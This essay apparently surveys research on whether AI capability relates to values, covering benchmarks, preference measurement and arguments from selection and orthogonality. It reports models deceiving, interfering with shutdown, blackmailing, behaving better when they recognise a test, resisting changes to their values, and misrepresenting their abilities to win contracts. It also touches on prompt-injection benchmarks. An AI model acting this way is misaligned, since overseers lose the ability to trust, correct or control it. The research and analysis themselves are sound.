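Two tests from October 2026 show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *DecepEval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived at similar rates despite their different capability scores. When the test encouraged deception in coding tasks, Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar ability. More capable models generally deceived less when using tools but slightly more when coding.

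*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Models from different developers sometimes scored similarly on avoiding harm too. GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.06 points higher than Kimi K2.6 on capability but only slightly higher on avoiding harm.

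Researchers can compare developers more fairly by matching them on capability in advance. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests for bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power, uses 24 models from the United States and China. The two groups average 58.2 and 60.4 on capability, so a large difference in their behaviour would be hard to attribute to capability.

### Weak models that look safe

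A model may avoid doing harm because it is unwilling or because it is unable. Suppose weak and strong models both attempt a harmful task 40 percent of the time, but weak models fail half the time and strong models always succeed. A test that counts only completed harm would show a rate of 20 percent for weak models and 40 percent for strong ones. The more capable models would seem to have worse values, even though both groups are equally willing to do harm.

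Some real benchmarks work this way. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the audit, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models from local developers in several countries with prompts designed to get harmful help. Attacks tended to succeed less often on models that gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers (correlation −0.81). Several of those models probably scored as safe only because they didn't understand the prompts.

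The audit gives an example from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, produced usable output in only 116 of 300 cases and resisted the attack in 32 percent of those. Its score would be 74 percent if unusable outputs counted as safe and 12 percent if they counted as successful attacks. More capable models produced usable output more often, so how unusable outputs are counted also affects the correlation between capability and score.

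*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tries to separate safe behavior from mere inability in agents that operate phones. Across eight models, general capability had a correlation of only 0.24 with a safety score meant to exclude inability. With so few models, this is weak evidence of independence, but the score is closer to a measure of values than one that counts inability as safety.

### From behaviour to values

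Even a capable model's behaviour in a test doesn't reveal which goals it pursues for their own sake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes testing whether models will misbehave as much harder than testing what they can do. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that interferes with its own shutdown less than other models do. The model might care less about its survival, or it might be more reluctant to disturb any process that humans have set up. Both explanations fit the test result, but they predict different behaviour when something other than a shutdown threatens the model.

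Their solution is to change one feature of a situation at a time and see how behaviour changes. For example, if a model interferes more when interfering would save it, that is better evidence of a wish to survive. They varied 12 features in 11 settings and collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models. Six of the features, such as a threat to replace the model, gave it strategic reasons to misbehave. These six explained behaviour about as well as the other six, and this did not change with the models' capability.

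There is some evidence that more capable models react more strongly when their goals conflict with those of humans, although models vary a lot. An average rate of misbehaviour would hide this, because two models could misbehave equally often overall even if only the more capable one did so mainly when its goals conflicted with those of humans.

Tests of rare behaviour can also be biased against the model used to develop them. Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no misbehaviour and had to adjust their scenarios until some appeared. If they had used only one model for this, they might have found weaknesses particular to that model and made it look worse than its rivals. They reduced this risk by choosing models at random as they made the adjustments.

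Capable models may also recognise that they are in a test. Suppose every model would blackmail someone in 20 percent of real cases. Weak models never recognise a test, while strong ones recognise half of all tests and behave perfectly in those. The measured rates will be 20 percent for weak models and 10 percent for strong ones, so the more capable models will seem to have better values. The error could also go the other way if a model that recognises a scenario as fictional plays the villain because nobody will get hurt.

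Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether the scenario implied that humans would review the model's actions, and this was not among the features with the largest effects. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that treats the scenario as a likely test may discount what it implies about oversight.

Differences in release date can also create a correlation between capability and values. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a record in which they had already begun to misbehave and checked whether they would continue. Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided continuing about 91 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is larger but slightly older. Release date predicted the results better than size did. If safety training and capability both improve every year, they will be correlated across several years of models even if they are unrelated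 among the models on sale at any one time. The relationship among models on sale at the same time matters more here, because those are the models that compete with each other.

### Related models are not separate data points

The 40 models in Wang and colleagues' larger group came from no more than 12 developers, and models from the same lineage tend to have similar values for reasons unrelated to their capability. Treating the 40 models as independent observations therefore makes a correlation look more certain than it is.

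Biologists have the same problem with related species, and linguists with related languages. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021), a study of sounds in related Australian languages, calls it statistically invalid to treat observations from different languages as independent. The standard remedy, phylogenetic correction, uses the family tree to work out how much independent evidence there is. Joseph Felsenstein's 1985 version compares the changes that occurred after lineages split.

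Suppose that developers A and B each have two models, with these scores out of 100.

| Model | Capability | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80 | 70 |
| A2 | 90 | 65 |
| B1 | 50 | 40 |
| B2 | 60 | 35 |

Across the four models, capability and honesty have a correlation of 0.88. But within each pair, the more capable model is the less honest one. The positive correlation comes entirely from A's models scoring higher than B's on both measures.

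Felsenstein's method turns four models into three independent comparisons: A1 with A2, B1 with B2, and the average of A's pair with the average of B's. Capability differs by 10 points and honesty by −5 in each of the first two comparisons, and both differ by 30 in the third. The method then adjusts each difference for the time the two lineages have spent apart, because a typical difference grows with the square root of that time if traits change at random.

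Suppose each pair split six months ago and the two developers' lineages split five years ago. Each model in a pair has then had half a year of separate change, or one year for the two together. The corresponding figure for the comparison between developers is 9.5 years, including a small allowance for estimating each pair's ancestor from its average. We divide each difference by the square root of its time, then divide the sum of the products by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

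(−50 − 50 + 900/9.5) / √((100 + 100 + 900/9.5) × (25 + 25 + 900/9.5)) ≈ −0.03

So the correlation almost disappears, because the large difference between the developers had much longer to build up.

To apply this to AI models, researchers need a family tree, which developers rarely publish. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs one from the models' outputs by treating the words a model produces in a given context like variants of a gene, and it correctly recovers known families such as Llama and Qwen. The tree will still be uncertain, which the study of Australian languages dealt with by repeating its calculation on 1,000 likely trees. A harder problem is that developers also train models on the output of rivals' models, so branches can merge.

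Correction may also leave a correlation too uncertain to be useful. *Computational Typology* (2025) added a separate component for language families to a model of the correlation between two features of grammar. The new model fitted the data far better, but the correlation that remained at the level of individual languages was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. Data from a dozen AI developers could easily produce an interval as wide.

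A simpler precaution is to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models, as Desai and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues resampled developers for some of their results, but the intervals for blackmail and leaks given above come from resampling single models, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Models that developers never release

All these studies cover released models. Choosing which models to release can create a correlation that did not exist among all the models developers built. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who pointed out in 1946 that two unrelated diseases can seem related among hospital patients, because either can bring a person to hospital.

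Suppose developers build 100 models, 50 strong and 50 weak, and half of each group have a scruple, K. Capability and K are independent across the 100. Developers then shelve the 25 models that are weak and lack K, because these have no selling point. Of the 75 released models, half of the strong ones and all of the weak ones have K, so the correlation between capability and K is −0.5. Someone who studied only the released models might conclude that capability makes scruples less likely.

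A different release policy could produce the opposite result. If developers instead shelved the 25 strong models without K because they considered them too dangerous, the correlation among released models would be 0.5. Real policies probably combine both rules, and without data on unreleased models it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

Whether this is a mistake to correct depends on the question. To find out whether training for capability changes values, researchers would need to study the models that developers built. But indirect selection works on the models in use, weighted by how much people use them, and it makes no difference whether training or a release policy caused the correlation. (The studies above give every model equal weight, so a market leader counts no more than a model that hardly anyone uses.)

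In the first example, the release policy raises K's share from 50 percent of the models built to 67 percent of those released. If the released models start with equal use and strong models have twice the fitness of weak ones, K's share falls to 60 percent in the next generation and keeps falling towards 50 percent, its share among the strong models. Competition gradually undoes the effect of the release policy, even though K does not reduce fitness and was independent of capability when the models were built.

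## Whether more capable models come to share values

More capable models may resemble each other more in their values than weaker models do, even if they are no more honest or cautious on average. Capability and values would then not be independent, because an agent's capability would predict how typical its values are.

Suppose weak and strong agents both average 50 out of 100 on honesty. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 among weak agents and 5 among strong ones. The correlation between capability and honesty is zero, yet 95 percent of strong agents score between 40 and 60, compared with 38 percent of weak ones. About a third of weak agents score below 30 or above 70, while almost no strong agents do.

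Selection on capability then makes unusual values rare without changing the average. If strong and weak agents start with equal use and the strong have twice the fitness, very dishonest agents (scoring below 30) and very honest ones (above 70) together fall from 16 percent of use to 11 percent after one generation and 1 percent after five.

When an agent either has a scruple or lacks it, however, convergence also changes the average. If 30 percent of weak models refuse to lie, strong models can be more alike than weak ones only if fewer than 30 percent or more than 70 percent of them refuse.

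### Measuring what models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. A model could answer only "A" or "B", and the experimenters also asked with the options swapped, in case it favoured one letter.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Models don't always give the same answer, so the fit treats each utility as a bell curve with mean µ and variance σ². The chance that a model picks x over y is

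P(x over y) = Φ((µx − µy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x 84 percent of the time. If each variance is 2, it picks x only 69 percent of the time.

Each model now has a list of 500 mean utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared every pair of lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. Models with higher scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, had more similar utilities, and this held across different types of model. Higher-scoring models also differed less in their utilities from the four models closest to them in MMLU score. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the main cause is pretraining on overlapping data.

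Some particular preferences also changed with capability. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, although there were exceptions.

Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. The experimenters took two outcomes that a model ranked differently and described a future in which its preference between them had flipped. The larger the model, the more it tended to dislike reversals of its strong preferences. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Developers can retrain a model regardless of its preferences, so a model's preference for keeping its values may matter more once models help design their successors.

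### How far to trust the measured preferences

Part of the apparent convergence may come from weak models answering inconsistently. Noise in a model's answers makes its fitted utilities correlate less with other models', even if their preferences are similar. Suppose the stable preferences of any two models correlate at 0.8. If these preferences account for 40 percent of the variation in weak models' fitted utilities and 95 percent in strong models', the measured correlation will be 0.32 between weak models and 0.76 between strong ones, even though the strong models' preferences are no more alike than the weak models'.

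Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test of consistency. A model that prefers a 10 percent fall in poverty to a kayak should not choose the kayak over a 20 percent fall. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 ladders after discarding unclear cases, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed the comparison between a ladder and another outcome if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

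The average pass rate was 59.5 percent across ten models, six of which were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. But when the models directly compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time.

The test is strict because one small dip fails the whole comparison. If each of the six steps up a ladder had the same independent chance of a dip, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean dips at about 8 percent of steps. A version's position on the ladder still helped predict choices in most cases. Models seem to have preferences, but a single list of utilities describes those preferences only roughly.

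Coherence did not rise steadily with size either. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent of the time, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 60 percent. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. They tested whether each model's answers were consistent with one another, so their results cast doubt on the measurements used to support convergence but don't directly contradict it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem when models estimated how much a person would pay for things.

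Stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of choices left out of the fit. They then had the models do writing tasks, such as essays and translations, for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won.

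Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2 percent of comparisons, about what chance would produce. The models were able to do better, since the work they did when told to try hard beat their ordinary work in 77 percent of comparisons. They also did worse when winning would fund something harmful. So an aversion to harm seems to affect what models do, but their finer rankings of outcomes do not seem to. If so, agreement on those rankings is weak evidence that models share values, meaning what they pursue or refuse. Zhou and Ackerman replicated the finding that each model's choices are coherent, but did not test whether more capable models agree more.

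### Agreement among leading models

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found that ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, favored almost the same values. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into multiple-choice questions whose options each expressed a different value, such as security or achievement, and counted how often each model chose each of ten values. The correlation was at least 0.99 for every pair of models, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

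The contrast with people is less striking than it seems. Each person answered only about 107 questions that counted, spread over ten values, so chance alone would make people's profiles differ. The average person's choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average model's, perhaps because some options were simply better advice. All ten were leading models, so the results don't show whether agreement rises with capability.

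Models that give similar advice may still behave differently. When the same models filled in a standard questionnaire about their values, their answers correlated with their choices in the scenarios at only about 0.3. In the blackmail and leak tests described earlier, models behaved very differently from one another.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) places 106 models on the same ten-value scale as about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. It reports that advanced models score close together, while the scores of smaller open models are widely spread.

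Their figures for individual models fit this less well. Doubao 1.5 was 0.54 from the average person and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51 away, so these two advanced models must be at least 0.97 apart, while the average distance between people was 0.53. Nine of the twelve models they list as closed-source were closest to the same human type, which values excitement, power and independence, but six of those nine were OpenAI's, so they are not nine independent cases.

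### Values that depend on understanding

If capable models do agree more, one possible reason is that understanding the world better changes what an agent wants. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks competition favours agents that value intelligence itself.

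Taylor's main argument is that an agent's goals refer to things it believes exist, and learning can change those beliefs. A person who wants to act from free will may no longer know what to want after learning physics that seems to leave no room for it. The agent then has to translate its old goal into new concepts, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to do this when the new beliefs contradict the old ones. A simpler example, which is easier to accept, is that animals that can't do mathematics don't value mathematical beauty.

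Taylor's formal model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements using a betting market among computer programs. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so further computation never forces the algorithm to accept or reject them. It still revises its probabilities for them to fit the probabilities it assigns to other statements. Taylor suspects that values are similar, and that reflection affects every part of an agent's values to some degree.

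A commenter replies that arbitrarily intelligent agents could have any coherent goal that fits an accurate picture of the world. Even if that is right, capability and values could be correlated among actual agents. Taylor's rough guess is that the angle between intelligence and values is 3 degrees, and the commenter suggests 60. If these are angles between statistical variables, the correlations would be 0.999 and 0.5, but Taylor admits it is unclear what the guess measures.

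The thesis that more capable models come to share values is more convincing for large differences in understanding than for small ones. Today's leading models all know what a lie is, so differences in understanding probably explain little about which of them refuse to lie.

Taylor also points out that an agent's choices do not reveal its values separately from its beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is 40 percent and can choose a bet that pays 10 if it rains or one that pays 6 if it doesn't. The bets are worth 4 and 3.6, so it bets on rain. A second agent thinks the odds of rain are twice as high, making the chance 57 percent, but cares half as much about anything it wins in the rain. To this agent the bets are worth about 2.9 and 2.6, so it also bets on rain. The two agents would make the same choice between any bets on the weather.

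This is a problem for *Utility Engineering*. One of its outcomes is a national carbon tax in the United States, and how strongly a model prefers that outcome may depend on what it expects the tax to do. If more capable models have more accurate beliefs, they may make more similar choices even though their final values differ as much as before.

### Values learned along with knowledge

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn values and knowledge together from human text. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms, far too many to compare. A language model avoids comparing them by predicting plausible continuations, which in human writing are usually both correct and morally acceptable. It would not propose using people as raw material if asked to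 design an efficient paperclip factory. On this view, an intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant, and without them it would have too many possibilities to consider.

But a sense of what is relevant need not be a moral sense. A model that writes fraudulent sales letters also has to judge which lies are plausible, and it can learn this from the many examples in human writing. Heylighen accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and expects developers to prevent this with guardrails. So the values a model picks up with its knowledge are not always enough to make it behave well.

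Some evidence suggests that models mix moral and grammatical judgments that people keep separate. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked people and models to rate sentences for morality and for grammar. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.05 among people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in poor villages.

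This mixing was almost unrelated to the number of parameters in a model and tended to be similar within a model family. Cho and colleagues could also repair it by reversing the part of the model's internal activity that represented morality. Their evidence is indirect because they studied different kinds of goodness, not capability and values. It supports the idea that models learn different things mixed together, but gives no reason to think that the mixing is permanent or grows with capability.

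Fine-tuning is a more direct test of whether values and capability can be separated. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played the members using profiles from US census data. Training raised Llama's agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues report changing models' values without reducing their general capabilities. They also found that instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, changed values in directions that depended on the training recipe, not just on the model's size. The automated safety research by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, also suggests that values and capability can be separated.

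Developers can give models of similar capability different values, even if the models first learned values and knowledge from the same text. Most of the evidence for this comes from small models and from tests of what models say. It would be stronger if researchers had made equally large changes to the values of the most capable agents and checked how those agents behaved while doing their work.

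### Capability or common data

Heylighen's account suggests another explanation for convergence. If models get many of their values from text, those trained on similar text will tend to have similar values, whether or not intelligence makes any particular values more likely. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists likely reasons why models resemble one another, including overlapping web collections such as Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), similar training objectives and similar alignment methods.

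*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) looked for the stage of training at which models' answers to open-ended questions become alike. The answers were already very similar after the first stage of post-training, and requiring a fixed answer format was enough to reveal the similarity. Base models also showed signs of it. The paper concludes that post-training can amplify convergence but does not introduce it. This finding is about the content of answers in general. Values may depend more on post-training, as the large differences between developers' models suggest.

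*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that models' ratings of classroom teaching correlated more with one another than with experts' ratings, and suggests that shared internet text and a shared training objective are the cause. Unless the models were better judges than the experts, their agreement looks more like the result of a shared bias than of capable systems discovering the truth.

Capability and common data can also jointly make models' values converge, because a more capable model may learn the patterns in its data more precisely. Suppose that developers train models on two collections of text, which lead to average honesty scores of 30 and 70. As before, scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 among weak models and 5 among strong ones. Strong models trained on the same collection will have similar scores, but the averages for the two collections will be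 40 points apart at both levels of capability. A study that used only the first collection would find convergence and might wrongly conclude that intelligence itself leads to a score of 30.

Researchers could tell the two causes apart by training weak and strong models on each collection and checking whether the averages move closer together as capability rises. Comparing commercial models is less informative because their training data probably overlap and developers rarely publish the details.

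If models share values because they train on common data, their values could diverge once developers rely more on private records or on material written by their own models. But *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of 105 models, notes that models increasingly train on a web that other models helped to write, which could keep their data similar. If the data did diverge, a developer could build a model as capable as its rivals but with unusual values, and selection on capability would no longer remove those values.

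## Do an agent's values affect whether it wins?

A developer who builds a very capable model with unusual values still has to find users for it. Whether those values spread then depends on whether they help or hurt the model against equally capable rivals. The main argument that they do neither is that a capable enough agent can do whatever wins, whatever its final goals are.

### Copying the winning strategy

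The argument has four premises:

1. A capable agent can work out which strategy is most successful.
2. It can follow that strategy whatever it values.
3. Its values stay the same while it does so.
4. It can later spend its gains on what it values.

If all four are true, an agent that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to make paperclips will behave alike while they compete. Both will earn money, improve their skills and avoid making enemies. Neither goal gives its agent an advantage over the other, so the goals are fitness-neutral.

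*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gave the idea its usual name. Christiano considers an AI with goals that people don't want. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is useful for many different ends, as money is.

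The name comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if the opening move had not happened. An extra mark never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible. But this proof depends on both players winning in the same way, by getting three in a row. Agents with different values want different things, so Christiano also has to assume that good plans for almost any long-term goal begin with acquiring the same kind of influence.

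An agent can grow much faster if it waits to spend resources on what it values. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, which grow by 20 percent a year if fully reinvested. One gives a tenth of what it has to charity at the end of each year, so it grows by only 8 percent. After twenty years it has 4.7 times its original resources and has given away another 5.5 times that original amount. The other reinvests everything for twenty years, so it has 38 times its original resources and can then give all of them to charity. Until then it competes as well as an agent with no interest in charity.

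An older version of the argument is about settling space. Suppose two civilisations send out self-copying probes, and one adds instructions to create good lives for people once there is nowhere left to expand. If the extra instructions slow its probes by one part in a billion, they fall ten light years behind over a journey of ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can get, so the race ends before the gap matters much.

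Competition between AI agents has no known end point. If a value makes agents 1 percent less fit than their competitors in each generation, the share of agents holding it falls from 50 percent to 27 percent after a hundred generations. For competition that may go on indefinitely, the argument holds only if the value does not reduce fitness at all, or if something else restores the value as fast as it declines.

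### Impatience and ignorance

Many agents may be unwilling to wait. Christiano responds by considering only people's long-term preferences. If people control 90 percent of all resources but save only a fifth of them for the distant future, while AIs with other goals control 10 percent and save everything, then people save 18 percent of all resources and the AIs save 10 percent. This gives people 64 percent of long-term influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that does not affect the rest of the argument.

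In the comments on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai calls this too glib. He argues that even a one-time loss could waste much of the future's potential if people would, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the long term. Christiano replies that he shares this worry, and adds that people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

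The loss happens only once if every agent that saves for the future saves everything. But an agent that keeps spending on its values, like the one that gave to charity every year, falls further behind each year.

Good planning can make up for values that don't help an agent compete. A salesman who loves selling and one who hates it but is saving for retirement may work equally hard. Suppose a value lowers a short-sighted agent's fitness by 10 percent in each generation, but a good planner can avoid nine-tenths of that reduction by postponing what it wants. If half the agents hold the value at the start, the share after ten generations is 26 percent among short-sighted agents and 47 percent among planners. If short-sighted agents become good planners after the first three generations, the share after ten is 40 percent.

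On this view, competition will select most strongly on values while AI agents are still short-sighted and inconsistent, as people often are. Later it will mainly select for long-term planning, and values will matter less. How much of a value like concern for humans survives depends on how many generations pass before good planners take over and on how common the value is among the first good planners, since their success will spread whatever values they have.

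An agent also has to know what wins before it can copy it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market that charged for each token, agents got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so one with a wordy prompt couldn't find out that it should be brief. When agents can't tell what wins, their existing habits determine which of them succeed. AI agents in real markets usually know more, but developers may not always know why users prefer one model to another.

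Wei Dai raises a similar problem for people competing with advanced AI. If an AI's strategy is too subtle for people to understand, they can't copy it without help from an AI that understands it and is on their side.

### Values that rule out a winning move

The case for neutrality is much stronger for goals about how the world turns out than for limits on how an agent may behave. An agent that wants to cure malaria can earn money now and spend it on malaria later, but an agent that refuses to lie can't lie now and make up for it by being honest later, because it objects to the lie itself. Many of the values that developers try to give their models, including the scruple in the hypothetical market, are limits on behavior.

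How much a scruple reduces an agent's success depends on the best alternative it allows. If lying would close 12 sales in every hundred attempts and the best honest pitch closes 11, an agent that refuses to lie loses about 8 percent of its sales. If an honest pitch also closes 12, the agent loses none.

There is some evidence that deception helps agents win. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Because each agent changed itself, deception could spread without any honest agent going out of business.

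Obedience can also prevent an AI from making winning moves. Developers want AI to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and respects what its users want. Wei Dai argues that people make all kinds of mistakes about how to achieve their goals, so an AI that defers to those mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands their goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. Rivals could also exploit the users' mistakes.

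Christiano replies that he means an AI that follows a request like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", not one that follows an order to start a car company because the user has heard that car companies are profitable. The AI he has in mind could use any strategy it knew of. It would pursue what users would want if they thought carefully, even if they couldn't tell which resources would be useful.

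Under that reply, corrigible AI is more competitive, but its corrigibility is harder to check. The more the AI acts on what users would want after reflection, the less they can rely on their present wishes to judge whether it is obeying them. Another commenter, trying to follow the exchange, listed six senses in which a preference could be short-term or long-term.

AI may also help more with some goals than with others. Profit is easy to measure, so an AI can learn quickly whether it is making money. It is much harder to measure whether people are living well. If AI does help more with goals that are easy to measure, people who want profit will gain more from the same AI than people who want something harder to measure, and their share of resources will grow even if nobody's values rule out any strategy.

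### The cost of checking successors

An agent that postpones pursuing its goals also has to make sure that its successors keep those goals. This requirement is the main point of disagreement in a debate about whether competition will ever stop shaping values.

Some people argue that an agent's values affect whether it wins because some values help it compete. For example, an agent that loves hard work may do better than one that loves leisure. The usual counter-argument is that a far-sighted agent that loves leisure will work hard now and rest later. The reply is that this plan succeeds only if the agent's successors still love leisure when the time comes to rest. An agent that cares about its successors' values has to check them, while an agent that is happy for any successor to have power does not.

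An agent can be fairly sure what an exact copy of itself wants without much checking, because computers can compare copies of a file and correct errors. But an exact copy is no more capable than the original. To stay competitive, an agent needs successors with new designs, whose values are hard to predict. A careful agent may have to delay or reject a promising design. It may also make fewer copies of itself, in case experience changes some of them and they turn against it.

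Suppose a careful lineage takes twelve months to produce each generation, including two months of checks, and a careless lineage skips the checks and takes ten. If each generation doubles the lineage's size, then after five years the careful lineage has grown to 32 times its original size and the careless one to 64 times. An agent that only wants to have many powerful successors would skip the checks.

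However, carelessness spreads only if successors inherit it. Suppose a careful agent's successor has a 98 percent chance of keeping its parent's values, including how much care it takes, and a careless agent's successor has an 80 percent chance. After five years, the number of agents with the careful founder's values has grown about 29-fold, while the number with the careless founder's values has grown only 17-fold. At these growth rates, careless agents would have to pass on their values in at least 88 percent of successions to spread faster than careful ones.

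An agent's values might well affect whether it wins. A precise concern for human welfare could go wrong in many ways, whereas indifference to what successors value is compatible with almost any other goal and may be easier to pass on. There are therefore pressures towards both faster change and more faithful inheritance, and competition may favour an intermediate amount of checking of successors' values. If it does, values will keep varying between generations, so there will always be differences for competition to select among.

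Some goals could be harder to pass on than others even if, as the orthogonality thesis suggests, a mind with any goal could compete at any level. The thesis therefore doesn't rule out that values affect which agents win. A more serious objection is that one dominant AI or government might end competition, although its own parts might then compete for influence inside it.

History is weak evidence that strict checking is a disadvantage. The most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe. But they also differ from stricter societies in wealth, trade and geography, so the comparison doesn't show how much tolerance contributed to their power. Checking AI successors could also become less of a burden if automated tests of values improve faster than the designs they have to check.

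### Valuing intelligence for its own sake

Checking its successors would also burden an AI that insisted they all make paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues more broadly against such goals. It builds on Nick Land's view that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself. Bostrom treats self-preservation, acquiring resources and becoming smarter as means useful for almost any goal. Land thinks that selection turns these means into ends, and that intelligence is the most important of them because it improves all the others.

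The essay argues that an AI that keeps improving itself in competition with others is unlikely to remain devoted to something like paperclips. To do so, it would have to keep its idea of a paperclip coherent while its understanding of physics changed completely, and reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. A rival that simply wanted to become more intelligent could avoid this extra work, and might win as a result. The essay still accepts that very strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't make an AI kind.

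An agent can pursue intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser, for example, can do research because research will eventually lead to more paperclips. The essay accepts this objection, but argues that success in competition also depends on whether an agent's motives survive reflection and unexpected events, and that a desire for paperclips would hold up badly.

This gives an advantage to robust goals in general, and it's not clear that intelligence is the most robust one. An agent that values intelligence also has to decide what counts as intelligence when its understanding changes. It may also pursue intelligence too far. Suppose an agent has already made its most useful discoveries, and another million dollars of research would earn back only $800,000. An agent that treats intelligence as a means will spend the money on something else, such as more computers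 or better security. One that wants intelligence for its own sake may do the research anyway and lose ground.

The essay also uses humans as evidence. Evolution gave people simple drives, such as the urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants built particle colliders and rockets. This is a reasonable example of goals becoming broader as understanding grows, but it doesn't show that people with broader goals have had more descendants or outcompeted people with narrower ones.

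One commenter objects that ants are very successful without being clever. If AI agents can copy themselves very easily and take useful features from competitors, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few brilliant ones. Someone replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Both points may be right, because they concern different kinds of success. A cheap model that does billions of small jobs can account for a large share of AI use while a more intelligent model makes the important decisions.

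The essay lists five findings that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models keep the exact goals they were trained on, even when their understanding of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards keeping their options open.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
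- A single AI locks in a simple goal before competition can select against it.

Only the finding about agents that lose would directly test whether valuing intelligence increases fitness. The first three findings are about whether an agent's goals change as it becomes more capable, which could happen without competition. Researchers could run the direct test by giving copies of one model different goals and letting them compete over many generations. They would need to define in advance what counts as optimising for intelligence, but a sympathetic commenter had trouble making the thesis concrete enough to bet on.

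### When success depends on other agents

The argument for neutrality assumes that an agent can find and follow the winning strategy by itself, but other agents may reward or punish it for the values they think it has. This effect would be stronger if customers chose agents partly for their values. Values in general would also matter more if agents could copy themselves without anyone's permission. Several experiments have let populations of AI agents change according to the agents' success, which makes it possible to look for effects of values among agents that run on the same model.

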